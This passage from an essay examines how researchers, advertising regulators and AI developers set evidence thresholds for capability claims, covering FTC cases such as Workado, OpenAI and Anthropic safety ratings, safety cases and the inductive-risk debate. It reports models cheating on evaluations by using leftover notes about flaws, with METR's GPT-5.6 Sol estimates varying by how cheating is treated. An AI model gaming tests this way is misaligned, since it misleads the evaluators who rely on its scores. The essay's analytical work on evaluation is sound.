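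The formula assumes that the user must decide now. Often the user can run another test first, and then there are two thresholds, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains for fever patients in Burkina Faso. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a final test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold.

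Suppose a second test of the invented model would detect the skill in 90% of models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of those that don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative one divides them by 9. If the test were free, each user should run it over a different range of probabilities:

| Use | Threshold | Range in which the test could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
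| Safety | 1% | 0.1% to 8% |
| Advertising | 80% | 31% to 97% |
| Publication | 95% | 68% to 99% |

At a starting probability of 36%, only the marketing team has a reason to run the test. A positive result would raise the probability to 83%, enough for an advertisement but not for a paper. A negative result would lower it to 5.8%, and the safety team would still keep its safeguards. It would drop them only if the evidence divided the odds by more than 55.

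A real test also takes money and time, which narrows these ranges. For the marketing team, the second test is worth running only if it costs less than about 6% of what the company would lose by failing to advertise a real skill. For the safety team, more testing before release mainly postpones the benefits, but after release an attacker may use the capability while the team is still testing for it.

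### Whose losses count

These thresholds depend on whose losses are counted in F and M. In medicine, the patient bears most of both, so patients can reasonably set different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues give each patient a weight for the harms of treatment. For blood thinners, a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as a new clot has twice the threshold of one who minds them equally.

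An AI developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through delays and lost sales, while much of the loss from a miss may fall on strangers. Suppose a miss causes a total loss of 99 units, of which the developer bears only 9, and a false alarm causes the developer to lose 1 unit. The developer's own threshold is then 10% instead of 1%. If a negative second test lowered the probability to 5.8%, the developer would drop the safeguards, though it would keep them if it counted everyone's losses.

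Advertising moves the developer's threshold in the opposite direction. The table's 80% threshold includes the losses of customers who buy a tool that doesn't work. If refunds and a damaged reputation would cost the company only a quarter as much as lost sales, its own threshold is 20%, and it would run the advertisement at 36%. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore advertise a capability on too little evidence and require too much evidence before guarding against it.

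The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which Price discusses for other reasons, is a similar case. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the rockets, advised against launching in freezing weather. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected to the delay. A false alarm would have hurt NASA and Thiokol, but the miss did the most harm to the seven crew members, who died.

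Counting the public's losses doesn't always lower the threshold, because false alarms also harm the public. If the safeguards in the example above also cause users to lose 10 units of research and useful work, F rises from 1 to 11. Society's threshold is then 11/(11 + 99), or 10%, the same as the developer's.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set the acceptable level of risk and require developers to show that they are below it. Its illustrative limits range from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from biological weapons made with AI. These limits are on the probability of harm, so applying them to a capability test also requires an estimate of how likely a capable model is to lead to harm. If a capable model had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a biological weapons disaster, and an incapable one had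 none, the limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow at most a 1 in 1,000 probability that the model was capable.

A fixed limit would prevent the developer from choosing whose losses to count. It would also stay the same however useful the model was, unless the regulator took usefulness into account when setting it. The developer would still have considerable influence over p, because it would produce much of the evidence and decide how hard to look for the capability.

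## How researchers, advertising regulators and safety policies set their thresholds

Researchers judge capability claims by convention, advertising regulators weigh a list of factors case by case, and AI companies write thresholds into their own policies. Almost nobody who judges these claims calculates F/(F + M). The consequences of error affect all three approaches, but so do habit, law and the burden of proof.

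### Conventions in research

A p-value below 0.05 is the best-known threshold in science, and no authority sets it. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed it in the 1920s as a convenient cut-off, and journals and teachers kept it. Some fields have since adopted stricter thresholds. Particle physicists claim a discovery only at "five sigma", where chance alone would produce such a strong result about once in 3.5 million experiments. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease use a cut-off of 0.00000005 because they run the equivalent of about a million tests at once, and a cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false links.

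Like geneticists, AI evaluators run many comparisons at once, though on a smaller scale. If a laboratory compares two equally good models on twenty independent benchmarks, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level. Laboratories often list that many benchmarks in launch tables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Researchers who claim a discovery bear the burden of proof. Peer reviewers read the argument but rarely rerun the experiment, so the main check is replication, which may come years later or never. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats.

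These conventions only loosely constrain AI researchers. Many benchmark results first appear without peer review, in preprints or company launch posts. The big conferences do review papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars, but they may answer "no" and cite the cost of computing. In 2021 its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An accepted paper has met its reviewers' threshold, but other reviewers might well have set a different one.

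This does less harm than it might, because many benchmark papers make modest claims. The invented researcher's sentence, that the model exploited 18 of 50 programs within three attempts, only reports what happened and needs no significance test. The problem arises when readers take it to mean that the model is good at hacking. Replication is also much easier than in psychology, since anyone with the code and enough money can rerun a benchmark in days. But they also need the settings, which the audits of databases and benchmark papers found mostly missing, and the model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn.

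When a published result turns out to be wrong, its authors may post a correction or the journal may retract the paper. The authors' reputations may suffer, but nobody compensates the people who spent a year building on the result.

### The reasonable basis rule in advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they advertise it. In its policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim implies some support, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. An advertiser without evidence therefore breaks the law even if the claim later proves true. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek, but the company cannot use that evidence to replace what it should have had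 before advertising.

How much evidence an advertisement needs depends partly on its wording. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. It must also be able to support whatever the advertisement implies on a reasonable reading. If customers read the invented marketing sentence as meaning "usually", 18 programs out of 50 would not support it. A slogan such as "the future of security" would need no evidence, because nobody could test it.

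If an advertisement refers to no particular kind of support, and nothing else shows what customers expect, the FTC weighs six things. They are known as the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy:

- what kind of claim it is
- what kind of product it describes
- what happens if the claim is false
- what good it does if it is true
- how much it would cost to obtain the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable

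Three of these correspond closely to parts of the decision rule. The consequences of a false claim are F. The benefits of a truthful claim are M, because customers lose them if the company doesn't report a real capability. The cost of developing evidence is the price of another test.

The formula has no term for expert opinion, but a training paper from ANA (2024), the American advertisers' association, calls it "typically the most important" factor. Advertising regulators therefore take much of their threshold from researchers. This works well for drugs, because experts largely agree on what makes a good trial. Regulators have less to draw on for AI, where the standards of evidence for performance claims are still under development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). As long as evaluators disagree about how many runs to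 report and how to score them, a company can probably find an expert who considers its evidence reasonable.

The threshold also varies within the law. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable evidence" for objective claims in general, but scientific evidence for claims about health benefits or safety features. It is unclear whether an advertisement that a model "cannot exploit defended software" describes a safety feature. If it does, the company would need stronger evidence to advertise the model as harmless than as skilled.

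Some critics think the FTC already asks for too much evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that excessive demands discourage companies from giving consumers useful information and conflict with the constitutional protection of commercial speech. On this view, the FTC has underestimated M in the formula. This is a fair worry for a small firm that cannot afford a study, but less so for a large AI developer, which has usually run the tests already.

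Britain's advertising code, enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority, similarly requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The authority can have an advertisement withdrawn and publishes its rulings, but it cannot impose fines.

### Workado and the 98% claim

Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for a tool that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the tool mainly for use on marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on such text.

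The students tested the model on a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text. Their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado had advertised the result for academic text.

The FTC was careless with these figures too. Its press release gave the tool's accuracy on general text as 53% and quoted an official who said it did no better than a coin toss. But 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified. If half the texts in the test were AI-written, and both figures come from the same run, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human ones. That is much better than a coin toss, but the tool could still harm honest students. In a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, about 42% of the essays it flagged would be theirs.

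Both figures are far below 98.3%, so the mistake made no difference to the case. A fairly good record already existed, which is awkward for the idea of a common record. The students had posted all their results publicly, and Workado quoted the best one. A customer could have found the others only by working out which model the tool used and looking it up.

To remedy this, the FTC at first proposed requiring Workado to post a description of its evidence on the relevant web page within a day of making a claim (*Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2025). The FTC's summary of the final order omits this duty. It lists duties to have competent and reliable evidence for future claims, keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. According to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*,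 the evidence must meet "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields", which again leaves the threshold to experts. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

A first error of this kind can cost a company little. None of the terms the FTC lists requires Workado to pay anything, although breaking the order could cost it up to $53,088 per violation. CFO Dive reports that the operators of Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" to small businesses, will pay $50,000, about a quarter of 1% of the roughly $19 million the FTC says their customers lost. That case was largely about promised earnings and refunds, so it is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat an inflated benchmark score. But a company that expected such a penalty would have little reason to wait for better evidence before making a claim.

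The American advertising industry also regulates itself, through the National Advertising Division. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the faults that the division keeps finding in AI advertisements. Some companies advertise features they have not released, and some base productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements. Others publish demonstrations that their products cannot consistently match. The invented company could easily do this by filming one of the six programs that its model exploited on all three attempts.

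Neither body is likely to protect the public from a model that is too capable. A second note by Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about those capabilities. A company that exaggerates its model's hacking skill is therefore more likely to face an FTC case than one that sells a model with real hacking skill and describes it accurately.

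### Regulation G as a precedent

American securities law ties flattering figures to standard ones more directly. Listed companies must report their results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many also publish their own measures, such as operating income without expenses they call "non-recurring". Since March 2003, Regulation G has required companies that do this to also publish the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which is a schedule of the differences between the two. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out these requirements in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*. If an executive gives one of the company's own measures in a speech, the company may put the reconciliation on its website and tell the audience where to find it.

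Suppose the invented marketing team advertised a success rate of 47%. With the numbers assumed earlier for refusals, broken programs and repeated successes, a reconciliation would look like this:

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempts at all fifty programs | 24% |
| Count a program as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded | +12 points |
| Leave out four programs that could not run | +3 points |
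| Leave out eight programs that the model refused to attempt | +8 points |
| Advertised figure | 47% |

The company could keep advertising 47%, and each reader could undo the adjustments that don't suit their purpose. For example, a customer who can make only one attempt would read the top line.

The SEC's staff have had years to learn how companies get around such a rule. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) warns against adjusted figures that leave out one-off losses but keep one-off gains, and against adjusting this year's figure but not last year's without an explanation. An evaluator might do much the same in a benchmark chart by leaving out broken tasks that the model failed but keeping leaked ones that it passed, or by comparing a new model's vote over 64 runs with an old model's single attempt. In filings and earnings releases, the standard figure must also be at least as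 prominent as the company's own. A company may not put its own measure first or in larger type, or call it "record performance" without describing the standard figure just as prominently.

Regulation G doesn't apply to capability scores, and a similar rule for them would be hard to write because Regulation G relies on GAAP to supply the standard figures that companies reconcile their own with. The SEC left out operating statistics such as subscriber numbers, and a benchmark score is more like a subscriber count than a profit, since it usually has no standard counterpart. Somebody would have to define one for each kind of test, perhaps the average over single attempts in a fixed harness, and keep it up to date as models improve.

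Reconciliation has a limit even in accounting. The SEC's staff consider some measures so misleading that no amount of detailed disclosure would cure them.

### How AI companies turn results into safety ratings

In safety, the company that builds a model usually also chooses the threshold, runs many of the tests and interprets the results. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces this process through several developers' documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels for the three categories of capability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development.

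These ratings reflect a judgement of all the evidence and of how good the tests were, and no score triggers them automatically. OpenAI's staff compile the test results into a report for its Safety Advisory Group. The tests are meant to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model, so OpenAI uses versions that rarely refuse and the best harness it has, but it still treats the result as a lower bound.

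In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated its capability in biology and chemistry as High. The threshold for High was that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this threshold and had chosen a precautionary approach. The *GPT-5* system card later used almost the same wording. One member of staff, quoted by Fortune (2025), said he couldn't be sure that ChatGPT agent had the capability but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review.

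OpenAI's rating was a decision to act as if the model could help a novice, not a claim that it could. That decision is reasonable whenever the probability that the model could help is above F/(F + M), even if that probability is well below 50%. OpenAI gave no probability or threshold, so outsiders can tell only that it was willing to act on less than definitive evidence.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the agent did about as well on the dangerous capability tests as older models like o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. It is unclear why the rating changed. The agent's tools may have made the same scores more worrying, or OpenAI may have become more cautious. Either way, readers who saw only the change of rating would probably have assumed that the scores had risen more than they had.

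According to the same commentary, this was the first time OpenAI's safety argument depended on its safeguards and not only on a lack of capability. A precautionary rating therefore shifts the burden of proof from showing that the model is incapable to showing that the safeguards work.

Anthropic relies more on written argument. In the third version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, as Samadi notes, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises a strong case for safety instead. Risk reports describe the threats, the evidence about capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

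Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for roughly the known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

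These two findings need very different evidence. Wrongly finding that a model has reached CB-1 leads to unnecessary safeguards, many of which Anthropic already used for earlier models, while wrongly finding that it has not reached CB-2 could leave a far worse danger without adequate protection. The CB-2 finding is a rule-out claim, and the admission about well-resourced actors suggests that the model was not far below the threshold. The claim may still be right, but a reader would want to know how hard the evaluators tried to disprove it.

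### What a rule-out claim needs

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that the reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is not. Nuclear power and aviation already use such cases. For a model that seems too weak to do serious damage, the developer makes an inability argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break it into six steps, and the invented safety team's sentence, "The model cannot exploit defended software", does badly on nearly all of them:

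| What the argument needs | What the invented safety team has |
|---|---|
| A red team has identified the ways in which users or the model could cause the harm | One way, breaking into defended programs |
| Anything that fails the test tasks could not carry out those plans either | Ten programs, and no reason to think they are easier than real targets |
| The model fails the tasks even after further training on them | Thirty failures without such training |
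| Further training reliably brings out the skill if it is there | No evidence |
| The model remains incapable for as long as it is in use | No evidence |
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding plans | No evidence |

Fine-tuning, or further training, makes poor elicitation a less plausible explanation for a model's failure. If a model still fails after training on human demonstrations of a task, Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the demonstrations. They warn that extending this conclusion to other methods could be difficult to justify, since a red team is unlikely to find the best possible harness for any task. The developer might instead argue that better harnesses will make little difference, or promise to watch for them and test again.

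The argument holds only if all six steps are true. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold 74% of the time. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each step. If a step is false, the model may still be too incapable to be dangerous, but the developer can no longer claim to have shown this.

In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer must keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million per year. No test could confirm this directly, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer instead has to estimate the probability that the model has a capability that could lead to one. If a capable model had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing the event and an incapable one had none, the developer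 could release the model only if the probability that it was capable was below one in 10,000.

For the invented claim about defended software, thirty independent failures reduced the probability that the model was capable from 10% to 2.3%, which is still about 230 times the threshold of one in 10,000. Reaching that threshold would take only 137 independent failures, but this assumes that a capable model would succeed once in twenty attempts in the harness the team used. If a poor harness cut that rate to once in 1,000, the team would need about 7,000 failures. The number of attempts is usually easier to defend than the assumption about elicitation, and most of the six steps exist to support that assumption.

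Buhl and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to cover the improvement expected from a year of better prompts and harnesses, plus some further training. If real progress uses up this margin, the safety case expires and the developer has to write a new one. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking safety cases and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines them. They also suggest that reviewers read each safety case alongside a "risk case" for the opposite side, as in a trial. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

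The three systems differ most in what happens to the person who was wrong:

| Use | Who sets the threshold | Who must prove what | What happens after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Each field by convention, then individual reviewers | Authors must support a positive finding | Correction or retraction, possibly years later; often nothing |
| Advertising | The regulator case by case, relying heavily on expert opinion | The company must have evidence before it makes an objective claim | An order to stop and notices to customers; sometimes a payment, and fines for breaking the order |
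| Safety | Mostly the developer, in its own policy | The developer must show that the model lacks the capability or that its safeguards are good enough | After a false alarm, the developer can relax the safeguards; after a miss, it can tighten them or withdraw the model, but it may be unable to undo the harm |

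## Whether the record can be kept separate from the decision

A civil court and a criminal court can hear the same witnesses and reach opposite verdicts, because a criminal conviction takes stronger proof. Decoupling would treat AI tests in much the same way. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The same facts about a test bear on every use of the result.
2. Evaluators can state those facts without choosing a threshold.
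3. Each user can apply their own threshold to the facts.

If all three are true, one record can serve researchers, marketing teams and safety teams. But evaluators design a test with some use in mind, they make judgement calls when they score it, and many readers wouldn't know what threshold to apply.

### Whether the same facts bear on every use

A run made for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. OpenAI recommends a different set-up for each of three kinds of claim, and each set-up leaves something open that another user may need to know:

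| Claim | Recommended set-up | What such a run leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user might have | Whether it beats another model under equal conditions |
| This model does better than that one | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | What either model could do in a harness built for it |
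| These safeguards are good enough | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary, within a stated budget | How well the model works for an ordinary customer |

OpenAI leaves out a fourth kind of claim, about how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to elicit anything from it. It says more research must come first, because a harness that supports longer work may also change which unintended behaviours appear.

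Comparisons between models and tests of the most a model can do call for opposite methods. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example of a good comparison. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting for every model in a batch, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it enlarged the task suite and moved to new testing software, it retested models in the new set-up so that a difference in scores would reflect the models rather than the change. A safety team looking for the most a model can do would instead keep changing the harness for as long as the score kept rising.

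The most thorough test can't stand in for all the others. A customer who uses a model through an ordinary interface learns little from its score in a harness that specialists spent a month building. Even in safety work, more effort isn't always better. OpenAI warns that a test that gives the attacker too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise a difference between two models may only be a difference between two graders. Whether they should also standardise prompts and settings depends on their goal. An evaluator who wants to know how a particular prompt works with different models has to keep it the same. One who wants to know what a model can do has to find a prompt that suits it, because a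 prompt that works badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

None of this rules out a common record, because one format can hold several runs. The invented laboratory could file its 150 attempts as a comparison, then add a second set made with the best harness it can build and a third in which a red team attacks the model's safeguards. The network recommends labelling each log as a debugging or final run, and a second label could name the claim the run was meant to test. Readers could then find the run that fits their question, or see that there isn't one.

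If each of the 150 attempts cost $2, the comparison cost $300. A capability run with 20 attempts at each of the fifty programs, and ten times the token budget per attempt, would cost about $20,000, excluding the cost of building the harness. The network accepts that independent evaluators often can't afford everything, but it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should put first.

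The harder problem is that developers have no commercial reason to do some of these runs. They do have commercial reasons to run comparisons for their launch tables and to find out how well a product works in ordinary use. They may even pay for strong elicitation of a skill that customers might want, such as finding security flaws in software. But customers aren't asking how much a model could help with biological weapons, and a high score on that test can only delay the launch. Such tests depend on a developer's own safety policy, a government institute, a legal duty or an outside funder. If none of these leads to testing, the shared record will contain comparisons but no results on dangerous capabilities.

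OpenAI partly addresses this for its own models by asking outside evaluators of capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, because users are likely to work through the same interface. A compulsory baseline would take fairly little work and would give every record at least one run that readers could compare across records. The baseline wouldn't support a claim that a model "cannot" do something, since an attacker doesn't have to use the same harness.

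So no single run is equally relevant to every use. A collection of labelled runs can come close, if someone funds the runs with no marketing value.

### Whether evaluators can state the facts without a threshold

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this question since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, anyone would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concludes that if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, then so is making value judgements.

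An AI evaluator faces this choice when deciding to stop eliciting. Suppose the invented team goes back to the ten defended programs, tries a dozen harnesses without success, and stops. If it then writes that it "fully elicited" the model, it has accepted the hypothesis that a thirteenth harness would have failed too. Suppose the thirteenth would have cost $50,000 and had a 2% chance of success. If knowing about the skill would avert an average loss of $100 million, the attempt is worth $2 million and the team stopped too early. But the attempt is worth only $20,000 if the skill would just bring in $1 million of extra sales, and then the team was right to stop.

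Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied with a form of decoupling: scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same evidence could justify inoculating a pet monkey but not a child. Accepting or rejecting the batch once and for all would therefore be wrong for one of them, but the same probability can inform both decisions. On this view, the invented team should report that one more harness would have about a 2% chance of success, rather than claim to have elicited the model fully. Each user can then decide whether 2% is low enough.

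Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that ordinary science looks nothing like his account, since Maxwell's equations appear in electrodynamics textbooks as laws, without a degree of confirmation.

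Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, strengthens Rudner's argument by distinguishing private decisions from public ones, a distinction that is useful for AI evaluators. People may be about 2% confident of something without having decided anything, but publishing the figure is an act with consequences. Somebody has to judge when the estimate is good enough to publish, and an estimate that a release depends on deserves more checking than one in a blog post.

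Probabilities also depend more on the evaluator's opinion than raw results do. The 36% probability that the invented model can exploit new flaws came from a starting probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 5. An evaluator who started at 1% would get about 5% from the same log, and one who started at 30% would get 68%. Evaluators can instead publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply the starting probability, although the ratio still depends on a guess about how many programs a model without the skill would solve from memory.

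### Judgements made before anyone calculates a probability

Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values enter much earlier than this. Before anyone can calculate a probability, scientists have to choose a method and classify the data, and they can make mistakes at either stage that affect other people. Jeffrey's proposal doesn't help, because the people who use the results never see most of these choices and so can't weigh the risks.

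Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years, examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours, and published the counts in 1978. A pathologist read the same slides again for the American Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading produced different counts. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves, so they settled the classification by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

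A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers, and the limits on dioxins may end up too loose. One who classes them all as malignant will make the limits too strict, which costs industry money. There is no neutral way to class a borderline growth, and Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee the consequences of an error must consider those consequences.

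AI evaluators have to make the same kind of choice about runs in which a model may have cheated. Suppose that only one attempt succeeded on each of five of the 18 programs exploited in the invented test, and reviewers then discover that the model had found notes on the flaw in a leftover file every time. If these runs count as successes, the model exploited 18 of 50 programs, or 36%. If they count as failures, it exploited 13 of 50, or 26%. If the reviewers leave the five programs out, the figure is 13 of 45, or 29%. The spread can be much larger in a real test. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating.

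Hiding the origin of each case from the reviewers would help, but perhaps not much. Douglas explains that in the dioxin study, the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the rats' livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those groups. Those rats also had most of the borderline growths. If stronger models cheat more, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, disputed runs will be concentrated among them. A strict rule about cheating would then lower the scores of the models that worry a safety team most, even if the reviewers didn't know which model they were looking at.

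Douglas argues that values can help scientists decide which errors are more acceptable when the evidence is uncertain, but that values aren't evidence and don't entitle scientists to believe what suits them. For example, the profit from a higher score is no reason to think that a disputed run involved no cheating.

### Hedged reports and their limits

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by making their uncertainty explicit and weakening each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, so that no serious risk of error remains to be weighed. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which can give a range instead of a single figure, or only an order of magnitude if even the range is in doubt. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't need a probability for every claim.

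Hedging deals well with the disputed runs. The statement "13 to 18 of the fifty programs, depending on whether runs that used the leftover file count" is about as certain as a statement can be, and the evaluators can write it without weighing anyone's losses. OpenAI similarly recommends that reports show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

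But the number of alternatives grows quickly. Three ways of treating the disputed runs, two ways of treating broken programs and two ways of treating refusals can give up to 12 different scores. Ten choices with two options each can give 1,024. No reader wants all of them, so the evaluators would have to pick a few, and they would again be choosing on the reader's behalf. A better solution is to save every run with its labels and let readers recalculate. In the dioxin study, later pathologists could recount the tumours only because the slides had survived.

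The study had 50 female rats at each dose. If a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would more often than not contain no extra case. Douglas reports that a two-year study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so a much larger one was hardly practical. Yet a larger study is one of the few ways to make both false alarms and misses less likely. With a fixed number of rats, a stricter standard of significance reduces false alarms but increases misses.

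Deciding when to stop eliciting a model's capabilities is like deciding how many rats to use in an experiment, because both decisions limit what data exist. The hypothetical team can report honestly that it stopped after twelve harnesses, but that doesn't help a safety team that needs the result from the thirteenth, which was never run.

Evaluators therefore have to decide how much evidence is worth collecting, and it makes sense to plan for the most demanding user. Jeffrey rejects a similar rule for verdicts, because if scientists accepted a batch of vaccine only when it was safe enough for children, the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. This objection is much weaker against a rule about evidence. When evaluators make more attempts than the marketing team needs, the marketing team can still apply its own threshold, and the only loss is the cost of running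 the extra attempts.

Even the name of a capability can contain a judgement. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so anyone who measures intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in an average American home. There is little to dispute if evaluators record the invented test as "exploited known flaws in fifty programs", but recording it as "hacking ability" makes a claim about what the fifty programs represent.

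### Whether each user can apply a threshold

The entries that involve the fewest judgements are also the hardest for most people to use. The invented test could appear in a record in five forms, and each needs the judgements of the forms above it as well as its own:

| Form | In the invented test | Added judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Everything the model did in 150 attempts | Which attempts to make |
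| Counts | 18 of 50 programs exploited | What counts as a success |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | How a model without the skill would have done |
| Probability | 36% | How likely the skill was before the test |
| Verdict | "Treat the model as capable" | How bad each error would be |

A researcher can work from the logs. A customer choosing between two products probably wants the verdict, and so does a manager who has to approve a release this week. Jeffrey compares a bet that the ice on a lake will hold with an attempt to skate on it. The person offering the bet can adjust the stakes to fit their confidence, but the skater can't arrange to fall in only part way. (A developer is slightly better off than the skater, since it can release a model to a few testers first.)

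Someone therefore has to turn the record into words that people can act on. In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, Stephen John argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Whoever set the 90% threshold chose to describe 89% and 91% differently, but allowed the same term for 91% and 98%. Steele likewise attributes scientific advisers' value judgements to the form in which they have to communicate their results.

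The translator may also care about different things from the reader. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, uses "epistemic risk misalignment" to describe scientists settling a trade-off between errors by values that their audience doesn't share. If the invented company decides its evidence is good enough to advertise the model, it has probably weighed lost sales against refunds. A hospital that reads the advertisement has to worry about its patients' records, which the company may not have considered.

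### Fixed standards and tailored summaries

One solution is to hold all public statements to the same high standard. John defends this in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, using the case of research on neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. An adviser with one client can fit the standard of evidence to what that client stands to lose. Scientists who address the public are talking to farmers, beekeepers and manufacturers at once, and any standard that suits one group's interests will be wrong for another. John concludes that these scientists should assert only what is so well supported that nearly anyone could rely on it, whatever their values.

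This would protect customers from the hypothetical marketing team. Nobody could publish the sentence "our model can exploit new flaws" if the probability that it was true were 36%. If the standard were 95%, anyone whose own threshold was 95% or lower could safely rely on any such sentence that was published.

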